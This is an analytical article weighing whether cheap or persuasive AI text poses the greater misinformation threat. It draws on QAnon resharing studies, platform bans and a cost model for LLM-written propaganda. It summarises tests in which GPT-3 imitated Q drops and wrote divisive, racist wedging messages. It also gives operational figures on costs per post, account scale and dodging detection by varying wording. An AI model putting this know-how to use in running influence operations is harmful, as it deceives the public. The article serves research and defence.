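# Cheap or persuasive: which kind of AI-generated text is the greater misinformation threat when conspiracy theories spread by resharing

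## The two threats and the steps between writing a falsehood and its effect

AI-generated misinformation is false or misleading material that a computer model has produced. Concern about the written kind centres on two properties, its low cost and its possible persuasiveness. One operator can produce thousands of posts for very little money, and those posts may change readers' minds at least as often as human writing does. The two properties are separate, since a persuasive message may reach nobody and even thousands of posts may fail to convince anyone.

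Conspiracy theories are a useful case for comparing these threats because people often spread them by resharing. Studies of QAnon, a conspiracy movement that began in the United States, find that most participants pass on material that a few people wrote. Some observers infer that cheap AI text is the bigger danger because it could give those participants an endless supply of material to share. Others conclude from the same finding that participants already had enough material, so making it cheaper to write changes little.

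### Models, falsehoods and operations

A large language model produces text using a neural network, a statistical model with up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes its training as trial and error over enormous collections of human writing. The network predicts the next word of a document, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to bring its predictions closer to the real text. A user types a prompt, which is an instruction or the opening of a text, and the model continues it. A cheaper second round of training on a few examples, called fine-tuning, can fit the model to a single job. The quality of the output improved quickly. A 2011 model continued the words "The meaning of life is" with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction". By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3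 could finish the same sentence grammatically, though with little substance.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the person posting it believes. Disinformation is content that someone spreads to deceive. A story can be both, as when its inventor lies and a reader passes it on in good faith.

A conspiracy theory blames a secret group for events. One example from *The Gospel According to Q* (2021) is the claim that Bill Gates created the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccination. QAnon grew out of "Q drops", messages that one or more people posted on anonymous message boards under the name "Q". Its central claim is that a cabal of satanic elites controls the world. Followers believe Q is someone at or near the top of Donald Trump's circle, but according to *Who could be behind QAnon?* (2023), journalists' investigations point to social media activists.

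An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its messages may be true or false. The best-known operator is the Internet Research Agency, which took part in Russia's effort to interfere in the 2016 US election. QAnon is different because most of its members are sincere and answer to no operator, but an operation can slip material into such a movement and let the members spread it.

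### Five steps

A campaign begins when someone writes the posts, comments or articles. It then needs accounts to post them from, usually under invented identities. Goldstein and colleagues recount how Internet Research Agency staff posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists. Slips such as a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical error can expose these accounts, and platforms remove the ones they find.

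The next step is distribution, which means putting posts in front of real people. An operator can gather followers, buy advertising or join existing groups, as Iranian agents did when they entered small Israeli WhatsApp groups and Telegram channels. If the posts catch on, the fourth step is resharing, in which real people pass the posts on to their own followers. Resharing costs the operator nothing and reaches people who would never follow a fake account.

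The last step is a change in belief or behaviour, and clear cases are rare. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, neither of which would have happened without the agency. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the US government had made the AIDS virus in a laboratory. Goldstein and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans believed this claim, but such a survey cannot separate the effect of the Soviet campaign from that of other reasons for distrust.

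Other researchers divide the sequence differently. Many borrow the "kill chain" from cybersecurity, a list of the stages an attacker must complete, reasoning that a defender needs to block only one. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, use five stages and cite an earlier scheme with ten. They also warn that the stages of a disinformation campaign overlap, repeat and run in parallel. The steps can also affect one another. Investigators often uncover a network because its accounts paste identical text, so a model that words each post differently may help the accounts avoid detection as well as reduce the work of writing.

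### Counting the effect

A simple identity ties the steps together:

**effect = number of posts × real viewers per post × persuasive effect per view**

Writing determines the first factor. Accounts, distribution and resharing determine the second, which excludes fake accounts' views of one another's posts. The third, the persuasive effect, is the average change in belief or attitude that one exposure causes. The distinction between the second and third factors follows the political scientist John Zaller, who separated receiving a message from accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) apply his distinction to AI in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They criticize most research for measuring only acceptance, because laboratory studies ensure that participants receive the message.

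Suppose a campaign publishes 100 posts, each post gets 50 real viewers, and two views in every thousand change a mind.

| Case | Posts | Real viewers per post | Minds changed per 1,000 views | Total minds changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| Twice the posts, same viewers for each | 200 | 50 | 2 | 20 |
| Twice the posts, somewhat fewer viewers for each | 200 | 40 | 2 | 16 |
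| Twice the posts, half the viewers for each | 200 | 25 | 2 | 10 |
| Same posts, twice as persuasive | 100 | 50 | 4 | 20 |

Doubling the number of posts doubles the effect only if the number of viewers per post doesn't fall. It may well fall, because people have limited time to read. If the audience has time for only 5,000 views in total, going from 100 posts to 200 just spreads those views over more posts.

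The same point holds for larger increases. If viewers per post shrink in proportion to the number of posts raised to the power −*a*, the total effect grows as the number of posts raised to the power 1 − *a*. When *a* is 0, every new post reaches new viewers, and when *a* is 1, new posts add nothing. A hundredfold increase in posts multiplies the effect by ten if *a* is 0.5, but only by about 1.6 if *a* is 0.9, which is less than the gain from making each post twice as persuasive. Cheap writing can raise the number of posts far more than anyone expects persuasion to rise, so the size of *a* matters a great deal.

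The identity counts a person ten times if they see ten posts. It also fits badly when an operator wants to distract people from an awkward story or make them distrust everything they read, since neither aim requires anyone to believe the posts.

### Shareability is not persuasion

Shareability, the likelihood that a viewer passes a message on, is part of the second factor. Small changes in it can matter more than equal changes in persuasion. Suppose a post reaches *d* people directly, each viewer reshares it with probability *s*, and each reshare brings *f* new viewers. Over all rounds of resharing, the post reaches *d* / (1 − *sf*) viewers, provided that *sf* is below 1. With *d* = 20, *s* = 0.02 and *f* = 30, it reaches the 50 viewers shown in the table. Raising *s* by a quarter, to 0.025, increases the number of viewers to 80 and the total number of changed minds from 10 to 16. Raising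 the persuasive effect by a quarter instead increases that total only to 12.5. The formula overstates the effect of resharing because it assumes that every reshare reaches people who have not yet seen the post, while members of a close-knit conspiracy network tend to follow one another.

People can share a message without being persuaded by it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of evidence on AI risks, describes an experiment in which people judged AI-written fake news about 20% less accurate than human-written fake news, yet shared both at similar rates of roughly 12%. A committed QAnon follower can likewise reshare a post that does not change their own beliefs. For this reason, Goldstein and colleagues call clicks and shares inadequate proxies for influence. They cite a comparison of Twitter users who had and had not interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts,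 which found no substantial effect on political attitudes in late 2017.

### The 2021 tests of GPT-3

*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) reports an early test of a language model on conspiracy material. Given a handful of sample questions and answers, GPT-3 replied as a QAnon believer would, describing QAnon as a high-level government insider exposing the "Deep State".

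A year later, Buchanan, Lohn, Musser and Sedova (2021) published a fuller study, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI gave them access to GPT-3 before the public had it, and they tested it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human involvement |
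| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a prompt such as a headline | Did well, and consistently after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten from a new perspective | Did reasonably well in a small test |
| Seeding | New narratives that could start a conspiracy theory | Imitated QAnon easily; followers' response unknown |
| Wedging | Messages to divide groups, for example by race or religion | Credible in minutes with a human partner, though it used stereotypes and racist language |
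| Persuasion | Messages to change readers' views | Survey respondents shifted on two foreign policy issues |

For the seeding task, Vice reported that the team gave GPT-3 six real Q drops as examples and asked for messages from a government insider who helps readers find the truth without revealing secrets directly. GPT-3 produced the same kind of clipped questions and hints, with QAnon's usual villains. This was an easy test because a Q drop is a string of fragments that readers complete for themselves, so GPT-3's tendency to drift from a storyline mattered little.

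The team matched the style, but Threatpost reports that they "were unable to test ethically" whether the messages would resonate with QAnon followers, and that they admitted this was a significant limitation. In terms of the identity, they had shown that the number of posts could rise but had measured neither of the other factors for conspiracy content.

The persuasion task did measure the third factor, but on a different subject. After respondents read five short messages against sanctions on China, the share who opposed sanctions doubled. GPT-3 wrote the messages but people selected them, so the result reflects their combined work. If few respondents opposed sanctions at the start, doubling that share could be a modest change in percentage points. The survey also showed the messages to every respondent, which no real campaign can do with its audience.

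The team advised defenders to target the infrastructure that spreads messages, such as fake accounts, and to put less effort into working out who or what wrote the text. *Disinformation at Scale*, Lohn and Musser's talk at the Black Hat security conference, showed that an operator posting once an hour from each account would need about 350,000 accounts to supply 1% of Twitter's daily volume. The team's advice fits the view that writing is not the hard part, but it does not prove it, because the team gave a different reason: GPT-3's text was so similar to human writing that there was little to detect.

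The study is now out of date as a measure of what models can do. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted its judgement that no existing autonomous system could replace all of the Internet Research Agency. Current models write platform-ready material in dozens of languages at marginal cost, according to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a safety test for information operations. Loth and colleagues found that 504 participants identified AI-written news fragments correctly only 58.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the models in that test are no longer recent. These improvements in writing do not show how QAnon followers would respond.

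### Two inferences from one fact

*Rise of QAnon* (2021) reports that most users in a QAnon network on Twitter shared information and did not produce it, and infers that a few key users drove the story. In the terms used from here on, a few producers, whose original posts others reshare widely, supplied many amplifiers, who mainly reshare. The cheap-text inference runs as follows:

1. Most participants in a conspiracy network are amplifiers.
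2. Amplifiers will pass on more material in total if someone gives them more that suits them.
3. A language model can write suitable material without limit and at almost no cost.
4. Therefore AI text can enlarge the spread of a conspiracy theory without persuading better than human text does, and its cheapness is the larger danger.

The never-scarce inference shares only the first premise:

1. Most participants in a conspiracy network are amplifiers.
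2. The few producers already write more than the amplifiers can pass on.
3. Adding to a supply that already exceeds demand changes little.
4. Therefore cheaper writing changes little, and AI text becomes more dangerous only if it persuades better, is more shareable or finds new viewers.

The first premise does not settle which second premise is true. A network of many amplifiers and few producers might have too little material or too much, and a count of who posts and who reshares would look the same in both cases. The two sides disagree about *a*, the rate at which viewers per post fall as posts multiply, and about the bottleneck, the step that limits a campaign's total effect so that improving the other steps adds little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distribution often costs more than generation, which favours the view that material was never scarce.

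*Why Slop Matters* (2026), an essay on mass-produced AI content, grants that the world as a whole has enough to read but argues that many niche audiences are too small to justify a human writer's work. Text could then be scarce for a small conspiracy community even if it is abundant overall. Another version of the cheap-text inference, which appeared in the 2021 report, is that if someone spreads many narratives, one may go viral. If each post has a one in 10,000 chance of going viral, 100 posts give about a 1% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 posts give about 63%. This works only if the odds per post stay the same as the number of posts grows, and if they depend more on the wording than on who posted it. QAnon fits the second condition poorly, because followers treat a particular set of Q drops as canonical and a perfect imitation from an unknown account would not be one of them.

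Several kinds of evidence could help decide between the two inferences. If resharing per original post stays level when a network's producers write more, that supports the view that cheap text adds to the threat. If it drops in proportion, that supports the view that text was never scarce. Campaign budgets would show what share of spending went to writing, and the records of operations that adopted AI would show whether more posts brought more real viewers. Evidence for the persuasive threat would be a clear advantage of AI text over human text per view, large enough to outweigh the effect of extra volume. The cleanest test would add machine-written posts to some conspiracy communities and not to others, then count the total resharing in each, but it faces the same ethical barrier that stopped Buchanan and colleagues.

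## Who writes and who reshares conspiracy content

The evidence that a few people write what a conspiracy movement reshares comes mostly from retweet networks, which map who reshared whom. Each account is a point, and if Ann has retweeted Bob, a link runs from Ann to Bob, weighted by the number of times she did so. Ann's out-degree measures the links that leave her, and is high if she reshares a lot. Bob's in-degree measures the links that reach him, and is high if other people often reshare his original posts. An account can score high on both.

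### QAnon on Twitter in the summer of 2018

For *Rise of QAnon*, three psychologists collected 834,787 tweets containing "qanon", "#q" or "#qanon", posted by 107,777 accounts between 29 June and 12 July 2018. Their retweet network has 98,352 accounts, 430,036 distinct links and a total weight of 655,216. They reasoned that a rough balance between producers and distributors would point to a grassroots movement in which many people add to the story, while a surplus of accounts with a high out-degree would mean that a minority produced the material and the rest distributed it. Out-degree had a much wider range than in-degree, so they concluded that most users were distributors.

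The figures they printed are these:

| Statistic | Out-degree (retweeting others) | In-degree (others retweeting the account) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 12,899 | 1,314 |
| Mean | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| Variance | 9,011.5 | 172.7 |
| Skew | 76.7 | 23.0 |

The figures as printed don't support the conclusion. In the network they describe, a few accounts did an enormous amount of resharing, while the number of times each account was reshared varied much less. That would show that a few people did most of the sharing, but the conclusion requires that a few people did most of the writing. The equal means don't support it either, because every link runs from one account to another, so the average numbers of outgoing and incoming links per account are equal in any network.

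The most likely explanation is that the in-degree and out-degree labels were swapped. The paper defines degree as a count of retweets, but that count would average 6.66 per account. The printed mean of 4.37 is the number of distinct links divided by the number of accounts, so the figures count different partners. If the printed labels were right, the maximum out-degree would mean that one account retweeted 12,899 different accounts in 14 days, more than an eighth of the network, at a rate of one new account every 94 seconds, day and night.

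A bot that retweeted every post with the hashtag might conceivably manage this, but one bot could not produce the printed variance. If someone picks a link at random, the expected out-degree of the account it leaves is

**mean + variance / mean = 4.37 + 9,011.5 / 4.37 ≈ 2,065**

So the average link would have to come from an account that retweeted about 2,000 different people in a fortnight. If the labels are swapped, the average link instead comes from someone who retweeted about 44 others and leads to an account that about 2,000 different people retweeted, which is much more ordinary for Twitter. The labels are easy to swap because researchers can also draw links from author to resharer, the direction the information travels, and out-degree then counts an author's resharers. However, the paper does not mention a problem, and its text repeats that some users retweeted up to 13,000 times.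 The swap is inferred from the arithmetic, and only the original data could confirm it.

On this reading, the conclusion still holds, but in a weaker form. A small number of accounts attracted a very large part of the resharing. The paper does not report what share of accounts got no retweets.

Plenty of people were also writing, going by the same numbers. If each unit of weight is one retweet in the collection, retweets made up 78% of the tweets. The rest were about 180,000 original posts, replies and quotations, or one for every 3.6 retweets. That is nearly 13,000 a day from a movement less than a year old. Most of them can't have been reshared much, because so much of the resharing went to a few accounts.

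The psychologists also looked for groups in which every member was linked to every other. They found more than 250 communities built from groups of three and none built from groups of eleven, and took this as further evidence against a grassroots movement. But a keyword sample makes such groups look sparser than they are. Two followers who retweeted each other about child trafficking without using a QAnon tag would have no link in this network.

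### What counts as an amplifier

Wang, Luceri and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Characterizing Behavioral Classes of Radicalization within the QAnon Conspiracy*, worked with a much larger collection: 242 million tweets about the US election, posted between 20 June and 6 September 2020. They kept the 1.2 million accounts that had posted at least 20 of them. From these they picked out a core of 6,486 "persistent QAnon users", who had written QAnon material themselves and had posted some in each of the five weeks before Twitter acted against the movement. They then gave every other account four scores:

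- the number of QAnon keywords and links in its tweets, divided by its number of tweets;
- the share of its profile text that consisted of QAnon keywords or links;
- the share of its retweets that went to the persistent core;
- the share of its own words that came from a list of 15,632 words and hashtags typical of the core.

A clustering algorithm, which puts accounts with similar scores together, sorted 947,597 accounts into six classes.

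| Class | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| A | Low scores throughout; many left-leaning accounts |
| B | Low scores; mostly right-leaning, with some prominent politicians |
| C | Very few tweets of its own, though their vocabulary resembles the core's |
| D, "amplifiers" | Many retweets of the core; few QAnon keywords in tweets or profile |
| E, "self-declared supporters" | QAnon terms in the profile |
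| F, "hyper-active promoters" | Many QAnon keywords and links in tweets |

Classes D, E and F together held about 9.4% of users. The scheme classifies accounts as amplifiers based on whom they reshare. Accounts that wrote very little ended up in class C, and many of them had no strong connection with QAnon. The clustering left out accounts with no tweets of their own, so every "amplifier" in the study is also a writer. Other people reshared what these accounts wrote. Class D received retweets from nearly every other class, and a retweet on Twitter credits the original author.

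The six classes can't show how many producers QAnon had, because Wang and colleagues set the persistent core aside before clustering. Two counts they used for screening give a rough idea. They found 227,721 accounts that had posted or reshared QAnon content, and an earlier study of the same period had found 92,065 that used a QAnon keyword in a tweet they wrote themselves. If both counts cover the same population, about four in ten of the accounts that shared QAnon material also wrote some. About 8% of the 92,065 were left-leaning, and a manual check suggested that most of those were ridiculing the movement. Even so, the claim that most participants only reshare describes the resharing better than it describes who wrote QAnon content or could have.

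In *For Whom the Bell Trolls*, Llewellyn, Cram and colleagues (2018) used the strictest definition of an amplifier, an account that only retweets in the collected data. They studied 419 accounts that Twitter had linked to the Internet Research Agency and that had posted about Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union or related topics. Over two years, 58% of these accounts' 3,485 tweets were retweets. On the day of the vote, 23 June 2016, they posted 398 tweets about the referendum, and all but nine (nearly 98%) were retweets. One agency account was the source of 186 of the retweets, and most of the activity fell between 2 and 4 p.m.

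All nine original tweets came from accounts that had also tweeted on other days, and Llewellyn and colleagues concluded that a producer can switch to amplifying when needed. Amplifiers may therefore not be a fixed type of user. These were paid staff who may have been following instructions, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how believers act. Still, the organisation employed writers, and its busiest day came from resharing. The scale was tiny, with 3,485 tweets in a collection of more than 70 million.

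The case also shows how much the results depend on whether researchers count retweets. Twitter left them out of its evidence to the US Senate on Russian activity. Without retweets, the agency's share of the Brexit discussion would appear to fall on referendum day, but with them included, it rose more than sevenfold.

### The Q posts and their interpreters

QAnon's founding text was very small. *The Gospel According to Q* counts 4,949 canonical Q drops, meaning posts that at least five of six fan-run archive sites list. Q wrote them over about three years, at four or five a day. A quarter contained no text, or only links and images. The rest contain about 77,800 words, excluding common words such as "the". That is roughly one book's worth, so cheaper writing would have saved almost nothing on the drops themselves.

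QAnon followers wrote far more than Q. Their main message board, /qresearch/, accumulated 10.66 million posts by November 2020, or more than 2,100 for every "drop", as Q's posts are called. From January 2018 it received over 10,000 posts almost every day. Followers had a lot to write about because they devoted themselves to "decoding" the drops, and an automatic test rated 99% of the drops as more incoherent than not. The research team found little threatening language in the drops and traced the calls for violence to interpretations by followers and interested parties.

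Followers who explain what a drop means are writing something new, and their explanations may be the part that persuades. This is a serious objection to the picture of a few writers and many resharers, and it is plainly right about volume. But a minority did most of the interpreting too. On Reddit, 20% of the users in QAnon forums wrote more than 90% of the comments. On Voat, a similar site where the movement regrouped, 346 people made all the submissions to a forum with about 20,000 subscribers. The most active Reddit user shared links to the archive sites over a thousand times, more than six times as often as anyone else.

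The operators of archive sites decided which of Q's drops were canonical, as their handling of a security breach shows. Posters on these anonymous boards could prove their identity only with a password-based signature called a tripcode. In March 2018 other people cracked several of Q's tripcodes, and for a while anyone with the passwords could post as Q. The researchers found 299 posts with valid Q signatures, 247 of them from that month, that no archive site lists.

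It isn't a clean test of the effect of extra supply, because the posts the team read mostly accused rival Qs of being fakes and offered no new revelations. Still, the site operators had real power over what followers interpreted. The movement grew even though one of the most popular early sites lacked 99 drops that the other five carried.

A language model could most easily add to the commentary, which followers were already producing at 10,000 posts a day. Its text could become part of the canon only if the people who maintained the canon accepted it.

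### Supersharers

Many studies of misinformation measure how few people do most of the sharing. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) matched Twitter accounts to US voter records by name and place, then followed the 664,391 matched people, who were very probably real, from August to November 2020. They counted a link as fake news if it led to a site that looks like a news outlet but lacks the editorial procedures that make news reliable. Their data therefore cover more than conspiracy theories, and links are classified by source rather than by story. In 17 of the 50 tweets the team checked that linked to such sites, fact-checkers had already refuted the main claim.

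Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg defined supersharers as the most prolific sharers who together account for 80% of the fake news links. They chose the 80% threshold themselves, and found that only 2,107 people, or 0.3% of the panel, were enough to reach it. Some concentration is normal on Twitter, where a small share of users writes most of the political content, according to Pew Research Center surveys reviewed in *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations*. But when Baribi-Bartov and colleagues compared fake news with hundreds of other topics in their *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), they found that a smaller group dominated its sharing than in 99% of those topics.

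Supersharers write little of what they post. On average, 74.7% of their tweets were retweets and 6.3% were original, with replies and quotations making up the rest. For the average panel member, the figures were 32.7% and 26.7%. A typical supersharer was a woman in her late fifties who retweeted manually. Based on several checks for automation, including posting times and the apps people used, no more than about 7% of supersharers were bots.

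So a few people can dominate the sharing of material that many people wrote. The study didn't count the writers, and researchers easily confuse concentrated sharing with concentrated writing. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (Kramer, Greve and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of the 2016 election as showing that 0.1% of accounts "generated" 80% of fake news, but that study measured sharing.

Supersharers do matter for reach. About 5.2% of the panel followed at least one, as did about a fifth of the people with the most fake news in their feeds. On average, 24.4% of the fake news available to a supersharer's follower came from supersharers, and 11.3% of followers had no other source of it. These are estimates based on what the followed accounts posted, since outsiders can't see what anyone read.

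The average supersharer posted 15.9 links to political news a day, of which 2.8 went to fake sources. Machine-written articles might have taken the place of some of the other 13. But supersharers may already have had plenty to post and chosen the fake stories from a large selection, in which case a larger supply might not have led them to share more. The study can't settle this because it recorded what they shared but not what they saw and ignored. Resolving the dispute over cheap text depends most on knowing what share of suitable posts heavy resharers pass over.

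### Superspreaders and bots

Kramer and colleagues identified people who had used the hashtags #coronahoax or #virushoax between February and May 2020, collected everything they tweeted that year, and traced their retweets to the accounts that wrote the original posts. After filtering, the data held 261,371 retweets of posts by 7,043 accounts. The researchers ranked these accounts in 27 ways, and one of the best was an adaptation of the h-index, a measure of academic influence. An account has an h-index of 10 if at least 10 of its posts have received at least 10 retweets each, so a single viral post does little to raise it.

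The seven accounts at the top of this ranking, 0.1% of the total, were responsible for 12.35% of the conspiracy-related tweets. The study also classed 918 accounts as bots and attributed 35,109 tweets to them. These accounts made up about 13% of the accounts in the final data and produced about the same share of the retweets. The seven human writers therefore contributed nearly as much as the 918 supposed bots.

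Both figures count ordinary partisan posts as conspiracy-related, because the researchers kept all of an account's retweeted posts if a language model judged that even one of them endorsed a conspiracy theory. The top accounts' favourite hashtags were about antifa and the Portland riots.

The bot count is probably too high because it includes every account that scored above 0.4 on Botometer, a bot-detection tool. When Baribi-Bartov and colleagues inspected supersharers with scores of 0.7 or more, only about 7% looked automated. The 918 accounts also wrote the posts that other people retweeted, so the data don't show how much resharing bots did themselves.

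Bovet and Makse (2019), in *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, used 171 million tweets from the five months before the vote to model whose activity influenced whose. They found that the top accounts spreading traditional centre and left-leaning news influenced the activity of Clinton supporters, while for fake news the mass of Trump supporters influenced the top spreaders. The model relies on timing, which is weak evidence of cause, since an outside event can move a crowd first and its favourite accounts a little later. But if the result is right, the leading producers of fake news were partly meeting existing demand, and a newcomer with more text to offer would be competing with suppliers who already responded to it.

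### What a retweet leaves out

All these studies count reshares, and some treat a reshare as an endorsement, but people also share to belong. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* reports that wanting to reach people on their own political side leads users to share more partisan material. *Fake news zealots* found that people mainly share tweets they think are true, and that belief raises the chance of a reaction more strongly when the tweet is false. The two findings are compatible, and retweet counts don't show whether someone shared a tweet because they believed it or to be sociable.

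Kramer and colleagues note that many conspiracy accounts and tweets had vanished before anyone collected them, so their ranking covers only what remained and may understate the influence of the worst offenders. *Rise of QAnon* is valuable partly because it uses tweets collected live, before Twitter deleted many of the accounts in January 2021.

The evidence is also old. Nearly all of it describes Twitter between 2016 and 2021, when researchers could collect tweets through a public interface. That access has since closed, and the site, now called X, has a different set of users. The networks studied all predate language models that could cheaply write the posts in them, so the evidence shows how conspiracy networks worked when people wrote all or nearly all of the text.

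### What happened when platforms removed accounts

A map of a network can show that a few producers attract most of the resharing, but not whether resharing depends on them. Removing their accounts is a better test. If a platform bans the leading producers and resharing falls permanently, nobody could replace them. If people reshare other producers instead, there was already enough text without the banned accounts. The test is flawed because a ban also removes a writer's followers, so resharing could fall even when other writers produce enough text.

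Twitter acted against QAnon on 21 July 2020, keeping the movement's material out of trends, search results and recommendations. Wang and colleagues cite a news report that it banned 7,000 accounts and restricted 150,000. They compared who retweeted whom before and after, measuring each class's retweets against the number it would have received if users had been assigned to classes at random. Hyper-active promoters lost retweets from every class, most of all from the most radicalised ones, while amplifiers were largely unaffected.

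This may have had little to do with the two groups' roles. Promoters filled their tweets with the keywords Twitter was looking for, while amplifiers mostly did not. Wang and colleagues suppose that users avoided the promoters for fear of suspension, not because they had lost interest in QAnon. Other research they review is consistent with this. Users dropped the obvious hashtags, adopted new ones and kept tweeting at a high rate. The number of tweets tagged #QAnon fell substantially, but new central accounts appeared and pushed similar content. People who had lost one set of writers found another within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of text. However, the comparison has no control group and covers only a few weeks in the summer of an election year.

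*The Gospel According to Q* traces two Reddit bans that had different outcomes. In March 2018, Reddit closed its first large QAnon forum for inciting violence. Followers moved to an almost unused second forum, which within seven weeks was busier than the first had been. By the time Reddit banned the second forum in September, its activity had reached twice the first forum's peak. After that ban, activity in the remaining QAnon forums was tiny by comparison.

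Q kept posting drops after both bans, and the archive sites kept publishing them, so the supply of material hardly changed. After the second ban, followers lost their gathering place on Reddit. Some carried on at Voat, which had a much smaller audience. Lack of access to an audience limited the spread here, and extra text would not have restored that access.

Simulations show larger and clearer effects. Deleting Kramer and colleagues' seven superspreaders removes 12.35% of the conspiracy-related tweets in their data, close to the 13.43% removed by the best possible choice of accounts. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues identified 1,639 supersharers from their behaviour in August 2020 and calculated that suspending them would have removed 66.8% of the fake news that the panel shared from September to November. They also calculated that a cap of 50 retweets a day would have affected fewer than 1%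 of ordinary users and removed 42% of the fake news that supersharers posted, along with 46% of their other posts.

The two deletions are not comparable, because one removes authors and the other removes people who mostly reshare. Both calculations assume that everyone else behaves as before. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* raises the possibility that smaller accounts may share enough to keep a story spreading after the large ones are gone. Events after July 2020 suggest that this concern is justified for authors. There is less reason to expect replacements for supersharers, because few people are willing to retweet by hand for hours every day.

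The largest real removal came in January 2021, when Twitter took down 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. *Rise of QAnon* cites a Washington Post report that misinformation then fell by 73%, and attributes the fall to the removal of Donald Trump and prominent Q accounts. Part of the fall, which was measured over one week that month, was due to timing, since Congress had just settled the election that most of the false claims were about.

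*Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* made a longer comparison, between later activity and projections from earlier data. Content from the political community that had included Trump's account dropped sharply, with an odds ratio of 0.14, where 1 would mean no change. Part of the drop later reversed, and the study cautions against judging the policy by that one community. It also cites earlier work suggesting that the removals reduced misinformation across Twitter as a whole. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* describes a divided literature on removals in general, in which some studies find that banned users move to less regulated sites and meet more radical material there.

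By December 2021 Twitter had suspended 23% of the supersharers, nearly all of them in the January purge, but 63% were still posting. Unlike the removals of July 2020, those in January included Trump and the best-known Q promoters. Anyone could still write what they had written, and many people did, but a new account could not bring back the millions of followers who had seen it.

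## What cheaper writing saves a disinformation campaign

The bans of January 2021 suggest that a campaign can easily replace its text but not its followers. If so, cheaper writing should save a campaign money without necessarily widening its audience. The saving depends on how much work people still have to do when a language model writes the text, and on how much of the budget went to writing before.

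### The price of a hand-written post

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) models what short social media posts cost a propagandist. The model starts with a campaign in which people write every post. If a writer earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *L* posts an hour, each post costs *w*/*L* dollars.

The figures for *w* and *L* come from press reports on Russian operations. Job advertisements for the Internet Research Agency in 2014 and 2015 offered the equivalent of $2.86 to $9.53 an hour. In 2022 Cyber Front Z, an apparently related organisation, offered a reporter for the St Petersburg outlet Fontanka a job at $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while Internet Research Agency staff who ran Twitter accounts had to post five or six times an hour.

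Musser treated every hourly wage between $1.41 and $9.53 and every rate between 5 and 25 posts an hour as equally likely, and drew random combinations. Under these assumptions, a post costs between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44. The average is higher than the roughly $0.36 found by dividing the middle wage by the middle rate, because slow writers raise it by more than fast ones lower it.

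### The model and its reviewer

AI companies charge for language models by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. Musser assumed 40 tokens a post, which cost between $0.0006 and $0.0024 at the companies' 2023 prices. An operator running a model on its own machines might pay ten times as much, so Musser let the model's cost per post, *IC*, range up to $0.024. If nobody checks the output, the operator saves almost the whole $0.44 per post and recovers each dollar of setup cost after 2.33 posts.

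Musser thought most operators would want a person to read each post before it went out, which adds two quantities. The review speed-up, *α*, is how many times faster a person can check a draft than write a post. The usable share, *p*, is the fraction of drafts that are good enough to publish, perhaps after a light edit. Someone who could write *L* posts in an hour can check *αL* drafts, so checking costs *w*/(*αL*) per draft and the draft itself costs *IC*. The operator needs 1/*p* drafts on average to get one usable post. Using the model is therefore cheaper than writing by hand if

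**(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L***

Because *IC* is so small, this roughly means that *α* must be larger than 1/*p*. A reviewer who has to read four drafts to find a good one must read more than four times as fast as they write.

Suppose *α* is 5, *p* is 0.5 and *IC* is $0.01. Each draft costs one cent to produce and 8.8 cents to check. A usable post takes two drafts on average, so it costs about 20 cents, and the operator saves about 55% compared with writing by hand. At these costs, using the model breaks even when 22% of its drafts are usable.

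Nobody had measured how quickly propagandists review drafts, so Musser let *α* range from 2 to 10, based loosely on studies of programmers who used AI to complete their code. This guess accounts for most of the uncertainty about the break-even point. On average, the model saved money once about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. Savings reached about 70% for a highly reliable model. If three-quarters of the drafts were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

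AI companies can watch for propagandists and close their accounts, but this removes little of the saving because an operator can download an open model that nobody monitors. If the open model is 90% as reliable as the company's, and both produce usable text more than half the time, monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of those ten million posts.

Several governments had already reached this scale without language models. Musser estimated from Twitter's disclosures that by December 2021, accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets, and accounts linked to Turkey about 15 million. Many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were automated quotations from the Quran. A language model could hardly have made such posts cheaper, though it would have made them more varied.

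### What has changed since 2023

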